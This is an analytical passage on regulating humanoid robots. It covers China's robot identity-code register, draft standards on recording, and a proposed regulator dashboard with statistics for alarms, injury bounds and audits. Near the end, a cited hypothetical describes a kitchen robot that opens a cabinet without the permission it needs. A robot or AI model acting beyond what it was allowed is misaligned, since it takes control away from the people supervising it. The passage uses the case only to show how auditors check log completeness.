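The American 30-second rule would be easy to apply to robots. A report on a robot accident could state whether a learned model, a remote operator or a fixed routine had been in control at any time in the previous 30 seconds. The recorder could keep the exact sequence, as the UN rules require for cars. An identifier for each accident would also prevent one injury from being counted three times if the manufacturer, the operator and the building's owner all reported it.

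China's practice of collecting sparse routine data and a detailed record around a fault would also suit robots, though at shorter intervals. The routine message could cover operating hours, software version and battery condition. A regulator would have to require exposure data from the start, because NHTSA's experience suggests that it is difficult to add once companies have built their reporting systems around incidents alone.

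Even without exposure data, a regulator could compare the mix of incidents. Jang did this for cars and found that crashes involving only one vehicle made up a much smaller share of crashes of driverless cars than of human-driven ones. If falls made up 40% of the incidents for one model of robot and 15% for similar models, inspectors would have a reason to examine its balance. They couldn't conclude that this model fell more often, because the others might have had more incidents of other kinds.

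Robots have no unit of use as good as the mile is for cars. Two cars that each drive a mile in the same city have done roughly comparable work, but one robot might spend an hour lifting boxes while another greets visitors or stands still. Distance walked would not reflect the risk of a robot injuring someone with its arms. Hours near people would be a better measure, but robots that detect people poorly would undercount those hours.

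Humanoid robots are also harder to compare with people than automated cars are. Governments have decades of statistics on how often human drivers crash, which researchers can use to judge automated cars. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a shop assistant bumps into a customer or someone drops a plate while loading a dishwasher, so for many tasks a regulator could at first compare robots only with other robots.

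Accidents involving indoor robots also leave less independent evidence. A serious road crash often produces a police report, witnesses and a damaged vehicle, and NHTSA uses police reports to check what companies tell it. A robot that falls beside a resident in a care home may leave no public evidence, so a regulator would find it much harder to notice that the company hadn't reported the fall. Satellite positioning also works poorly indoors, and a robot that locates itself by mapping the rooms creates another sensitive record.

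The Los Angeles ruling would be a weak precedent for collecting data from homes because it concerned riders who took rented scooters onto public streets. American constitutional law protects the home much more strongly, and a visitor filmed by someone else's robot may never have agreed to share data with its manufacturer.

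## China's register of humanoid robots and its planned recording rules

China operates the closest thing to a government monitoring system for humanoid robots. In late May 2026, a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened a national platform that gives each robot an identity code and keeps a file on it from manufacture to recycling. Firms enter the information, and unlike China's platform for electric vehicles, this one doesn't appear to receive data from the robots while they work.

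### The platform and its code

The platform covers research, manufacturing, market approval, sales, maintenance, decommissioning and recycling, according to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). An accompanying specification sets out what firms should do at each stage. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and the Chinese Institute of Electronics organised its drafting.

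In the Xinhua report *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (周, 2026), the committee's chair, Xie Shaofeng, argues that without a real-time, trustworthy chain of data, it is hard to tell whether user error or a product defect caused an accident. The platform provides a starting point for such a chain by identifying the robot, but the data on what the robot did would have to come from somewhere else.

The identity code has 29 characters in four parts. The example below is invented.

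| Characters | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country | CN |
| 3–6 | Company | A7K2 |
| 7–12 | Product model | HR0305 |
| 13–29 | Serial number of the individual robot | 20260611B00004172 |

All robots of one model share the first 12 characters, so a regulator could use them to list the robots that a recall affects. The 17-character serial number begins with a production date in the example, but the published layout doesn't specify how those characters should be used.

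A pilot in Hubei province uses the same length of code. According to humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot*, the country part of the code gives the brand's nationality. A Chinese company's robot built in a foreign factory would therefore carry China's code. The American restriction on foreign-made robots depends on where the robot was produced, so an American customs officer could not rely on the code to enforce it.

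According to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026), anyone who meets a robot on the street should be able to scan its code with a phone and see details such as its manufacturer, model and production date. The parents of the child whom a robot kicked at a public display could then name the manufacturer in a complaint, but they would still need to find out who was running the robot that day and which software it was using.

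### Duties over a robot's life

Under the specification, the manufacturer must have quality controls for the whole production process and give each robot a code that nobody can change. Any humanoid robot sold or used in China must then have an entry in the product information system. This wording covers imported robots and should also cover robots that a company builds for its own factory and never sells.

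A repair firm that replaces a key part needs authorisation from whoever manages the robot. It must also "rebind" the code, which presumably means linking it to the new part, and test the robot again. Suppose a robot injured someone a month after getting a new left arm. If the firm had followed the rules, the register would show that the arm had been replaced, and investigators could ask for the test results.

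周 mentions no similar duty for software, which is a serious gap. If the specification treats only hardware as a key part, a manufacturer could replace the learned control model in thousands of robots without changing any entry in the register.

Before recycling a robot, its owner or the recycler must erase all stored data and remove all links to its code. This protects people whose faces, voices or homes the robot recorded, but it could destroy evidence. A company could scrap a robot soon after an accident and say it had to erase the log. The rule therefore needs an exception for robots involved in an injury or a dispute, or a requirement to copy the relevant records first.

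### How many robots have codes

By early June 2026 the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots, covering over 200 models from over 100 companies. Unitree, one of the largest manufacturers, had connected all its robots' codes to the platform. In November, the technology site IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) still gave the same total.

These numbers are large for a system that had just opened, but the platform covered only about half of China's humanoid models. The industry ministry said in July that China had developed more than 400, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Some of the missing models may be prototypes that nobody outside the companies that built them has used.

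The share of robots covered is probably higher. An editorial by the business outlet Yicai, republished by 证券时报 as *加强全生命周期管理，是人形机器人健康发展之基*, cites an estimate of 14,400 Chinese shipments in 2025. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from about 18,500, based on TechNode's figures, to 30,000, in ChinaTechNews. The two periods total about 33,000 to 44,000 robots, so 28,000 codes would cover roughly 63% to 85% of them. This comparison is rough because the platform's total dates from before the end of June, some robots went abroad, and companies may have obtained codes for robots they had not yet shipped.

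### Whether firms have to take part

The specification is probably not legally binding, although Chinese reports describe it as if it were mandatory. Under China's Standardization Law, only national standards can be mandatory, with narrow exceptions. The specification came out in May, before the country's first national standards for humanoid robots appeared in October.

If the specification is an industry standard, which ranks below a national standard, it is voluntary. The draft rules in *行业标准管理办法（征求意见稿）* (2023) would also forbid industry standards from imposing requirements such as licensing, approval or registration. A manufacturer could cite such a rule to argue that the specification can't require it to register anything. Yicai's editorial supports the platform but concedes that such standards rank low, and calls for national regulations to give them more authority.

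The government can still put pressure on firms in other ways. Members of a 20-city AI network, including Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Ningbo, and more than 30 leading humanoid robot companies have signed agreements to promote the system. A city could refuse to buy robots without codes. Fan Bin, an official at the ministry, said it would promote the use of the codes in places where robots work and speed up work on more detailed standards.

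### Extending codes to every kind of robot

On 5 November 2026 the ministry published draft measures that would give identity codes a firmer legal basis, as 每日经济新闻's *工信部公开征求《机器人产品标识码管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》意见* (2026) reported that day. IT之家 says the consultation runs from 6 November to 5 December. The measures would apply to all robots, including factory arms and non-humanoid service robots.

The new code would follow a national standard, GB/T 48541-2026. GB/T standards are voluntary, but IT之家 points out that a standard becomes binding in practice where a government rule requires firms to follow it. According to IT之家, the standard was still open for comment in November, so the code's layout could change.

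| | 29-character code | Code in the draft measures |
|---|---|---|
| Robots covered | Humanoid robots | All robots |
| Parts | Country, company, model, serial number | Manufacturer, product description, serial number, other |
| Source | Specification from the ministry's humanoid robot committee | National standard from the national robot committee |
| Legal force | Probably voluntary | Binding on manufacturers if the ministry adopts the measures |

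The draft lists no separate part for a country code, although the manufacturer's code could include one. The "other" part might hold information that the humanoid code lacks, but its contents are unclear.

中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) describes a system in which a manufacturer would enter its serial numbers on a platform, which would issue the complete codes. Before each robot left the factory, the manufacturer would mark it with its code in at least three ways: in digital storage, in a form that people can read and in a form that machines can read. All three must match, so an inspector could detect a label moved from another robot by comparing it with the code in the robot's memory.

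The manufacturer would have to file a robot's details within 20 working days of marking it, and would be responsible for their accuracy. A robot could therefore be at work for several weeks before it appeared in the register. A deadline tied to the robot's delivery would prevent this.

The draft also limits the number of codes, perhaps to stop firms from hoarding or selling them. Each year, a manufacturer could generally apply for up to three times as many codes as the robots it built the year before. One that built 1,000 robots in 2026 could apply for 3,000 codes in 2027, and the platform would cancel any that the manufacturer had not filed by 31 January 2028. A manufacturer that needs more codes could submit evidence of its output. Many humanoid robot companies might have to, because Counterpoint's figures imply that global shipments almost quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026.

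Manufacturers would file their own serial numbers for robots that left the factory before the measures take effect. It's unclear whether the 28,000 robots that already have 29-character codes would keep using them, and a robot with two official identities could be counted twice. 中财网 describes duties only for manufacturers. Unless the ministry adds duties for operators, investigators will be able to use the code to find the company that made a robot, but not the one that was using it.

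### The Shanghai "black box" and electronic fence

In June 2026 the National and Local Co-built Humanoid Robot Innovation Center announced three schemes at an industry conference in Shanghai, according to 证券时报's *一机一码”赋予每台机器人专属身份证*: the 29-character code, a "robot black box U-shield" and an electronic fence.

A "U-shield" in China is usually a small USB device that bank customers use to prove their identity and sign payments. The name suggests that the robot version would use cryptography to protect or sign records, as a tamper-evident data recorder would. But 证券时报 reports only the scheme's name, so it is unclear whether it would save camera images or a learned control model's decisions, how long it would keep them, or who could read them.

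The electronic fence is no better documented. The term normally means a virtual boundary that triggers an alarm or a stop when a machine crosses it. Such a boundary could keep a robot out of a children's play area, but it would not prevent the robot from kicking someone inside the permitted area. A log of each crossing would help investigators.

The centre announced its own "lifecycle management service platform" at the same event. The platform has the same name as the one opened in Beijing and uses codes of the same length, but how the two are connected is uncertain. The centre also plans a demonstration zone with a management system that would cover parts production, AI algorithm installation, delivery and routine maintenance. If that system recorded which algorithm was installed in each robot, it would include information that the reported duties under the national specification leave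 out.

### The first national standards

On 15 October 2026 the market regulator confirmed that it had approved China's first six national standards for humanoid robots. They take effect on 1 April 2027, according to 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). Five set technical requirements, and the sixth covers platforms for testing robots in simulation. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the number of one of the six as GB/T 48317.2-2026, and the prefix "GB/T" marks it as voluntary.

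The standards mainly cover how well a robot should perform. The Beijing humanoid robot innovation centre led the drafting of the part on movement, and its head of standards, E Lei, explained several of the figures in 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot near people should move at no more than 0.5 metres a second. It should update information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and it should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm. E described the figures as a minimum standard of performance.

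Some of the requirements that 北京日报 describes would make records more useful, though none of them is a duty to keep records. A robot that updates its posture 200 times a second makes 11.5 million updates in a 16-hour day, so it already produces the data for a detailed account of a fall. Its data recorder would only have to save the updates from around the time of the fall.

Auditors can check a robot's log against the speed limit. If the log showed the robot moving at 0.8 metres a second with a person half a metre away, an auditor could tell that it had exceeded the recommended speed. The robot would have to record its speed and the person's distance at the same moment, and the standard would have to define how close counts as "near".

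A robot that drops one rigid object in ten would still meet the standard's required success rate, and at 500 attempts a day it could drop 50. Most of these drops would be harmless, but a log that used the same code for every drop would not distinguish them from one that injured someone.

Common simulation tests could also help investigators, because firms would run their robots through the same scenes under the same rules. If a robot had recorded enough of an accident, an investigator might rebuild the scene on the simulation platform and see how the robot's software responds.

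### A mandatory standard on data recording

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots (工业和信息化部, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). One covers data recording and another covers managing the whole machine. These two could give the register's rules the legal force they lack. The other seven cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data and ethics (Stan, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, 2026).

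Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that don't meet a mandatory standard. A mandatory standard on data recording could therefore require every humanoid robot on the Chinese market to record its actions in the same way, which no European or American law yet does. But the proposal is at a very early stage. The ministry asked for comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start the projects, and drafting and approval would come later.

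Public discussion has focused on the ethics standard, and press reports mention the recording standard without describing its scope. A standard that required only fault codes and battery readings would be easy to meet, but those records would do little to explain why a robot kicked someone. To explain that, the records would also have to include the inputs and decisions of the learned control model.

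More is known about the planned ethics standard. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that it would require a unique code that nobody can alter, encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion of data within set time limits and irreversible destruction of a robot's data when it is scrapped. Robots would also need automatic safeguards in private settings.

These rules could conflict with the recording standard unless the ministry drafts the two together. Suppose a care robot stops filming in bathrooms to protect privacy, and an elderly man falls while it is helping him out of the bath. Investigators would have no images of the accident. The recording standard might therefore require the robot to keep recording its joint positions, contact forces and decisions even when its cameras are off.

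李 (2026), in *人形机器人需要全生命周期的严规管控*, reports that the science ministry's guidelines, published on 30 November, call for a way to switch control between robot and person, and for clear limits on what a highly autonomous robot may decide without human confirmation. They also tell developers to collect only the data a function needs. The recording standard could require robots to log each switch of control and each confirmation, because without those logs nobody could check afterwards whether a person had approved a risky movement.

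The table shows what each measure offered in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle platform and specification | In use; probably voluntary | Manufacturer, model, production date and changes of key parts |
| Draft measures on identity codes | Consultation period ended on 5 December | Identity and manufacturer of any kind of robot |
| Shanghai "black box" | Announced in June; no technical details reported | Unknown |
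| Six national standards | In force from 1 April 2027 | How well the robot should have performed |
| Planned standard on data recording | Comments invited on starting the project | Depends on the final text |
| Planned ethics standard | Comments invited on starting the project | Who is responsible, through a code that nobody can alter |

### The case for a central register

A register makes other evidence easier to use, although it can't show why a robot made a decision. If a manufacturer finds that one batch of knee motors can lock, a register that tracks key parts could show which robots contain those motors, including robots that have changed owners. Two accident reports with the same robot code and time probably describe the same accident. The code could also link an employer's injury record to the robot's log, even if the robot has a different name in each.

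A register also lets a regulator check whether a company's reports are complete. If a manufacturer has 2,000 robots in the register but sends accident data covering only 1,700, the regulator can ask about the other 300. American road safety officials have no list of active vehicles to compare with crash reports, because they don't require every company to say how many it runs.

The number of registered robots is also a first step towards measuring people's exposure to them. But the register counts a robot in storage the same as one that works among shoppers all day, so a regulator would still need to know how many hours each model spends near people.

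Yicai's editorial argues that once every robot has a permanent code, each company will have to take responsibility for its own robots when something goes wrong. The code would identify the company, but the editorial overstates what it can establish about fault. For example, if an operator steered a robot into somebody, the code would still lead to the manufacturer.

### State access and the cost to small firms

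A serial number alone reveals little about anyone, but the risk to privacy grows if the authorities connect it to the owner's name, the robot's location or data from its sensors. The electric-vehicle platform shows that Chinese regulators are willing to collect continuous location data from a consumer product, and a home robot would have much more sensitive information to send. According to 李, one of the public's main concerns is whether personal data will be safe while a robot is in use and after its owner discards it.

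Published descriptions of the platform say it will make government regulation more precise, but they do not specify which officials can search it, for what purposes, or whether they need permission. Rules on these points would matter more once the platform held owners' details or robots' records.

The November draft would require a code on every robot before it leaves the factory, apparently including exports, so a robot in a German warehouse could have an entry in a Chinese government register. The entry would not let anyone see through the robot's cameras, but Unitree's G1 has sent data to servers that researchers traced to China. Foreign buyers might reasonably ask whether anyone could match that data to the register.

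Manufacturers' main concern is cost. Marking a robot in three ways should be cheap, but running quality controls, filing records and retesting repaired robots require staff. Suppose this work costs a company 300,000 yuan a year. A company that makes 10,000 robots a year would spend 30 yuan on each, while one that makes 100 would spend 3,000 yuan on each. The market figures in Yicai's editorial imply an average price of about 108,000 yuan for a Chinese humanoid robot in 2025, so compliance would cost the smaller company nearly 3% of the price and the larger one 0.03%.

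The editorial predicts that strict rules will shift resources to large, compliant companies, while small ones specialise in particular uses. It presents this as a benefit because China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies by late 2025 and officials feared a flood of similar products. But more than half of those companies were start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and some may have had better robots than their paperwork indicated. Large manufacturers also have more say over the rules. Stan reports that UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard.

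Independent repair firms could also lose business. If the manufacturer controls the authorisation they need for every key part, it could refuse them and charge more for its own repairs. The ministry could reduce this risk by letting any qualified firm carry out the retest and update the register. It could also help small manufacturers by providing free filing software and phasing in the more expensive duties according to how many robots a company has in use.

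## What a regulator's dashboard would show

The dashboard below draws on the laws, recorder designs and vehicle schemes already described. It is not an existing standard, and a regulator would have to test it before relying on it. The thresholds and fleet figures are invented unless a source is named.

### Three levels of view

The dashboard's top level covers every fleet in a country and helps officials decide where to look. The middle level covers one fleet and shows which robots, sites or software versions account for a problem. The bottom level covers one event and shows the record from the robot's data recorder.

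Suppose the national screen shows that falls have doubled for one model since October. An official opens the data for the largest fleet of that model and finds that nearly all the extra falls involve robots running new software on polished floors. The official then requests the record of one fall, which shows the instruction, the movement the software selected and the force under each foot. Engineers can then work out whether the update caused the problem.

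| Measure | All fleets in a country | One fleet | One event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in service | Total by model and type of site | List by identity code | The robot involved |
| Robot-hours near people | Total by model and type of site | Daily total by site and software version | How close people were, and for how long |
| Injuries | Number and rate by severity | Date, task and severity | Account of the injury, matched to the log |
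| Near misses | Rate by model | Rate by task and software version | Distances, speeds and forces |
| Falls | Rate by model | Rate by task, floor and software version | Joint readings and anyone within reach |
| Safety stops | Rate by model | Needed, unnecessary and missed stops | Trigger, time and response |
| Remote takeovers | Share of hours under remote control | Number by reason | Commands and handover times |
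| Software versions | Share of robots on each version | Date each robot changed version | Fingerprint of the exact version |
| Robots not reporting | Share by manufacturer | Identity codes and last contact | Last entry before the silence |

The upper two levels need no names, addresses or images. They can describe a site as a home, a shop or a fenced warehouse. Only the event level is likely to identify a bystander or worker, so an official should need a case number to open it, and the system should log who opens it.

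### Definitions that two manufacturers would apply alike

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Robot in service | A registered robot that its operator has not declared to be in storage, under repair or scrapped |
| Robot-hour near people | An hour with the motors powered and at least one person within 2 metres; three people nearby for an hour still make one robot-hour |
| Injury | Physical harm from the robot, its load or something it knocked over, whoever was at fault; one entry per injured person |
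| Near miss | An unplanned contact without injury, or a moving part less than half a second from hitting a person at its current closing speed, except in contact the task requires |
| Fall | The robot loses its balance and comes to rest on anything other than its feet or wheels, including a person who catches it |
| Safety stop | A safety function overrides the requested movement by stopping, slowing or seating the robot; further triggers before work resumes belong to the same stop |
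| Remote takeover | A person elsewhere sends a command that changes the robot's movement; watching doesn't count |
| Software version | A fingerprint of all the control software and models; any changed file makes a new version |
| Robot not reporting | A robot in service whose daily summary is more than 24 hours late |

Under these rules, a hand 40 centimetres from someone and closing at 1 metre a second is a near miss, because it would arrive in 0.4 seconds. At half that speed it isn't. A regulator would need trials to set the limits. The 2-metre distance at least has a physical basis, since a humanoid robot of average height could fall and hit someone about 1.6 metres away.

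The last definition has a precedent in the electronic logs of American trucks. According to the vendor InTouch GPS, a logging device must flag a malfunction if it loses a required data source for more than 30 minutes in total over 24 hours. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* describes a fleet registry that marks each robot's capabilities as ready, busy, degraded, restricted or offline. Those labels would suit the fleet screen, except that "offline" could describe both a robot in storage and one whose recorder had failed, so operators would have to declare separately which robots are in storage.

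Safety stops are the hardest measure to define well. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in an automated car that either allows a proposed movement or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening without need or by failing to intervene when it should. Their invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two errors of each kind. A dashboard that reported only "four errors" would not show how many could have hurt someone. They found that such coarse data can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously overestimate a system's safety.

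Separating necessary stops from unnecessary ones takes work because, as Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on the simulation used. Manufacturers could do this for a random sample of perhaps 100 stops a month, and check contacts and near misses for cases where the robot should have stopped but didn't.

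The fleet screen should also show falls that happen soon after a safety stop, because separate totals for falls and stops would hide any connection between them. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a fall caused by cutting the power may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

Firms could learn to game almost any of these measures. A robot whose detector mistook shop mannequins for customers would record too many hours near people, and its injury rate would look lower than it was. A firm could also make its robots' stop triggers less sensitive so that they stop less often. The best defence is to show measures together, so that officials notice if stops fall while near misses rise. Auditors could also compare reported hours near people with a shop's count of visitors. Stops and takeovers should never appear in a public ranking, because it would mislead people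 as California's takeover counts did.

The dashboard must also distinguish missing data from a count of zero. In the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, a system that lacks the interface for a test receives the result "unsupported" rather than a pass or a fail. Likewise, the dashboard should show "not measured" under light contacts for a robot without force sensors, because showing zero could give the least-equipped robot the best record.

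### What a month without injuries proves

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 16 hours a day for 30 days logs 480,000 hours. Suppose that people are nearby throughout and nobody is hurt. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate r, the probability of having none in T hours is e^(−rT). This probability drops to 5% when rT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

3 / 480,000 = 0.00000625 per hour, or about 6 per million hours

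A month without injuries is therefore compatible with any injury rate from zero to about 6 per million hours. The upper limit comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In their guidance, they advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary reports of robot injuries either.

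The bound is much higher under more realistic assumptions. If people were nearby only a quarter of the time, the fleet had 120,000 relevant hours, and the bound is 25 injuries per million hours. If the manufacturer also replaced the software halfway through the month, the new version had only 60,000 of those hours, and its bound is 50 per million. To show that a version causes fewer than one injury per million hours near people, this fleet would need 3 million such hours. That would take 25 months without an injury or a software update, and few manufacturers would go that long without an update.

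Injury counts alone can't show that a new version is safe. Near misses and falls happen more often than injuries, so they can reveal a change sooner, though a regulator would have to check that they predict injuries.

Robots that send no data weaken the result further. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report no burglary with one where only 10% do. The first result is far stronger evidence that burglary is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 robots sent nothing, the original bound would rise from about 6 to 8 per million hours, and even that assumes the silent robots were as safe as the others, when an accident could be why a robot stopped reporting.

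### Setting an alarm

Suppose this fleet normally averages five incidents a month, counting injuries and near misses together. The count will vary by chance even if nothing changes. For independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count. An alarm set at ten or more incidents would go off in about 3% of normal months. If the true rate doubled to ten a month, the alarm would go off in only about 54% of months.

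With 50 such fleets, officials should expect one or two false alarms a month. They could raise the threshold, but would then miss more real problems.

| Alarm rule for each fleet | False alarm when nothing has changed | Chance of catching a doubled rate | False alarms among 50 fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more incidents in a month | 3.2% | 54% | 1.6 a month |
| 13 or more in a month | 0.2% | 21% | 0.1 a month |
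| 23 or more in three months | 3.3% | 92% | 1.6 a quarter |

Part of the three-month rule's large apparent advantage comes from waiting longer. If the rate stays doubled for three months, the monthly alarm at ten has a 90% chance of sounding at least once. The three-month rule does produce about a third as many false alarms, but it can be slower to detect a change. If the rate doubles only in the last month of the quarter, the three-month alarm has a 28% chance of catching it.

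Pooling fleets has a similar effect without the wait. Suppose three fleets of the same size run the same software and normally have five incidents a month each. If a faulty update doubles the rate in all three, an alarm set at 23 incidents for the whole group has a 92% chance of sounding within a month. If the rate doubles in only one fleet, perhaps because its operator removed a barrier, the chance drops to 28%. The dashboard should therefore check incident counts for each software version across fleets and for each fleet separately.

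All these thresholds have to scale with exposure. If the fleet grows to 2,000 robots used in the same way, ten incidents a month become normal, and an alarm fixed at ten would sound in more than half of all months.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids choosing a fixed window. Each month it updates a running score according to whether the count fits a doubled rate better than the normal one. For this fleet, with n incidents in the month, the formula is:

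new score = old score + 0.693n − 5, or zero if the result is negative

Here 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Five incidents in a month lower the score by about 1.5, while nine raise it by about 1.2. Three months with nine incidents each would not trigger the alarm at ten, but they would raise the score from zero to 3.7. The regulator uses simulations to choose a score at which to investigate that keeps false alarms at an acceptable level.

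English hospitals have had a system like this since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes monthly CUSUM checks on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts. The threshold gives each combination of group and trust a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, or up to 17 false alarms a year in total. Chance may explain 49 (19%) of the 255 alerts from January 2011 to November 2013.

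A robot dashboard would have the same difficulty with several measures. If officials tested six measures in each of 50 fleets every month, and each test had a 3.2% false-alarm rate, they should expect nine or ten false alarms a month. *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates*, which searched British records for faulty implants, notes that testing hundreds of components and combinations needs more sophisticated corrections. A dashboard covering many combinations of robot hardware and software would need them too.

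A useless remedy can also look effective if it follows an alert. Cecil and colleagues found that the risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert. They warn that some of this may be regression to the mean, because an alert tends to follow an unusually bad period and the next is likely to be more ordinary. If a robot fleet has ten incidents by chance and its manufacturer then issues a useless update, the count will probably fall anyway. Officials should ask for evidence that the update changed the robots' behaviour, such as the results of running the saved inputs through both the old and new software.

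An alarm is only a reason to investigate. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* recommends checking the accuracy of the data first. A jump in recorded falls might come from a new sensor that detects falls the old one missed.

### Live data, periodic reports or access on request

| Method | Cost | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data | High: permanent connections and staff on call | Seconds or minutes | Surveillance, and a valuable target for attackers |
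| Periodic reports | Moderate: firms compile them and officials check them | Days to months | Firms leave out or delay bad news |
| Access on request | Low until an inquiry begins | Days or weeks | The record has gone, or officials never learn that they should ask |

If each robot sent a one-kilobyte message every 30 seconds, fifty fleets of 1,000 robots would send 144 million messages, or 144 gigabytes, a day. Storing this data would be cheap, but few officials could do anything useful with it in real time. They couldn't stop a robot from falling, for example. They might be able to stop a bad update from spreading, but daily data would usually be fast enough for that.

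A regulator could sensibly combine a short automatic summary from each robot every day, a prompt notice of each injury, and access to detailed records on request. The robots would also send the hashes of their logs. In a case like Cruise's, officials could then demand the original video and check it against a hash they already held.

European authorities already monitor lorries in roughly this way. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires many lorries to carry a tachograph, which records speed, distance and the driver's activity. Authorities may read the stored data at any time, and the device must transmit it using publicly available protocols. Newer tachographs can also send a small amount of data by radio to officials at the roadside, who use it to choose which lorries to stop. The officials must delete this data within three hours unless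 it suggests tampering, and may not issue automatic fines based on it.

The tachograph rules also address some privacy objections. The device records a lorry's position only at certain points, such as the start and end of the working day, border crossings and after every three hours of driving. Officials, transport companies, workshops and drivers have cards with different access rights. Authorities may use personal data only to check compliance with specified transport laws. A robot dashboard could likewise record the type of site where a robot works without tracking it from room to room.

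Workers need further protection, because employers could easily use figures on remote takeovers to measure each operator's performance, and an operator who feared a poor score might hesitate to step in. The fleet view should show takeovers by reason and site, without operators' names, and the law should forbid employers from using the regulator's data to discipline workers. Bystanders are harder to protect because, unlike lorry drivers, they haven't agreed to work beside a recorder. Keeping their images out of the central store would help, but the images would still exist on the robot or its maker's servers.

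That central store would also attract attackers. Gong and colleagues treat telemetry and cloud services as possible sources of security risk, and note that a compromised cloud service could manipulate the information a robot's model receives. The regulator's connection should therefore be one-way, so that it can't be used to send a robot commands. If the store held only summaries and hashes, a breach would reveal working hours and incident counts, but no video from inside people's homes. Having no central store would also carry risks, because robots such as the Unitree G1 already send data to outside servers.

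Manufacturers will object that the data reveals trade secrets, which is a fair concern for customer lists, sales and perhaps the details of a model. A software fingerprint, however, identifies a version without revealing how it works. For a deeper inquiry, an auditor could run the model on the manufacturer's premises and take away only the results. The law should still list a few facts that a firm can't withhold from the regulator, including software versions, hours near people and the written account of each injury. Public pages could show less data, after a delay.

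### How an auditor would find missing records

An auditor could start by picking robots and dates at random and asking for their event logs. If a firm has lost or hidden 5% of its daily logs, 60 random requests have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing log (1 − 0.95^60). If the firm has hidden only one log in 1,000, the chance falls to about 6%. Random requests can therefore detect widespread failures but are unlikely to find a single concealed accident.

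The firm shouldn't know in advance which records the auditor will want. *Accounting for failure* quotes one person who said that English hospitals rolled out the red carpet for scheduled inspections, and the inspectorate at the time used unannounced visits to counter this. The auditor should also request a robot's records soon after the date they cover, because the recorder may overwrite video within hours.

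The auditor would look for concealed accidents by comparing the dashboard with records the firm doesn't control, such as employers' injury records, hospital reports and insurance claims. Repair invoices are also useful, since a robot with a new wrist and a cracked cover has probably fallen.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose employers recorded 20 injuries involving robots, and 16 of them also appear on the dashboard. The dashboard then seems to capture 80% of injuries, so if it lists 40, the true number is about 40/0.8, or 50. This assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an injury's chance of being on the other. In practice, serious injuries are more likely to appear on both, so 50 is probably too low.

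The easiest check is to look for gaps in a log's sequence numbers. If a robot's log goes from entry 4,102 to entry 4,105, two entries are missing. According to guidance on American truck logs from the compliance firm J. J. Keller, nobody can delete events, so each device's numbers should run without gaps. Edits on a server can have their own unbroken sequence. A robot should also include its latest number in its daily summary, because cutting off the end of a log leaves no gap. Like hash chains, sequence numbers can't reveal an event that the robot never recorded.

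A log with no gaps in its event numbers can still lack essential information. Qin and colleagues describe an imaginary kitchen robot that must put a mug on a table but needs permission to open a cabinet. One version opens the cabinet without asking. Another asks a supervisor, waits 1.2 seconds for approval and then opens it. Both finish the task, but the first version's log scores 0.6 for completeness and the second's scores 1.0, because the first has no entry showing whether the action was allowed. An auditor should therefore check that each event has its required fields as well as its number.

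### Software that already does part of this

Commercial software for AI agents shows that much of the dashboard is technically feasible. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns software agents' activity into evidence for auditors. Code inside the application records each call to a model or tool, with its time and result, and can mask personal data before sending the record to a server. The server links the records to show which action led to which, and raises an alert if, for example, the error rate passes a limit.

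Traccia also has a register of AI systems, an incident log and a queue of doubtful cases for people to review. It can export all this as one file with a cryptographic hash, and tag each item with the relevant article of the EU AI Act. It also flags operations that ran without a safety check. This would be particularly useful for robots, because a robot version could flag every hour in which a person detector was switched off.

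Traccia uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software records, so a firm can send its data to any compatible server. A regulator could use the same approach to receive data from competing manufacturers. But the manufacturers would first have to agree on fields for contacts, falls and joint movements, because Traccia's existing fields cover things like prompts, tool calls and costs.

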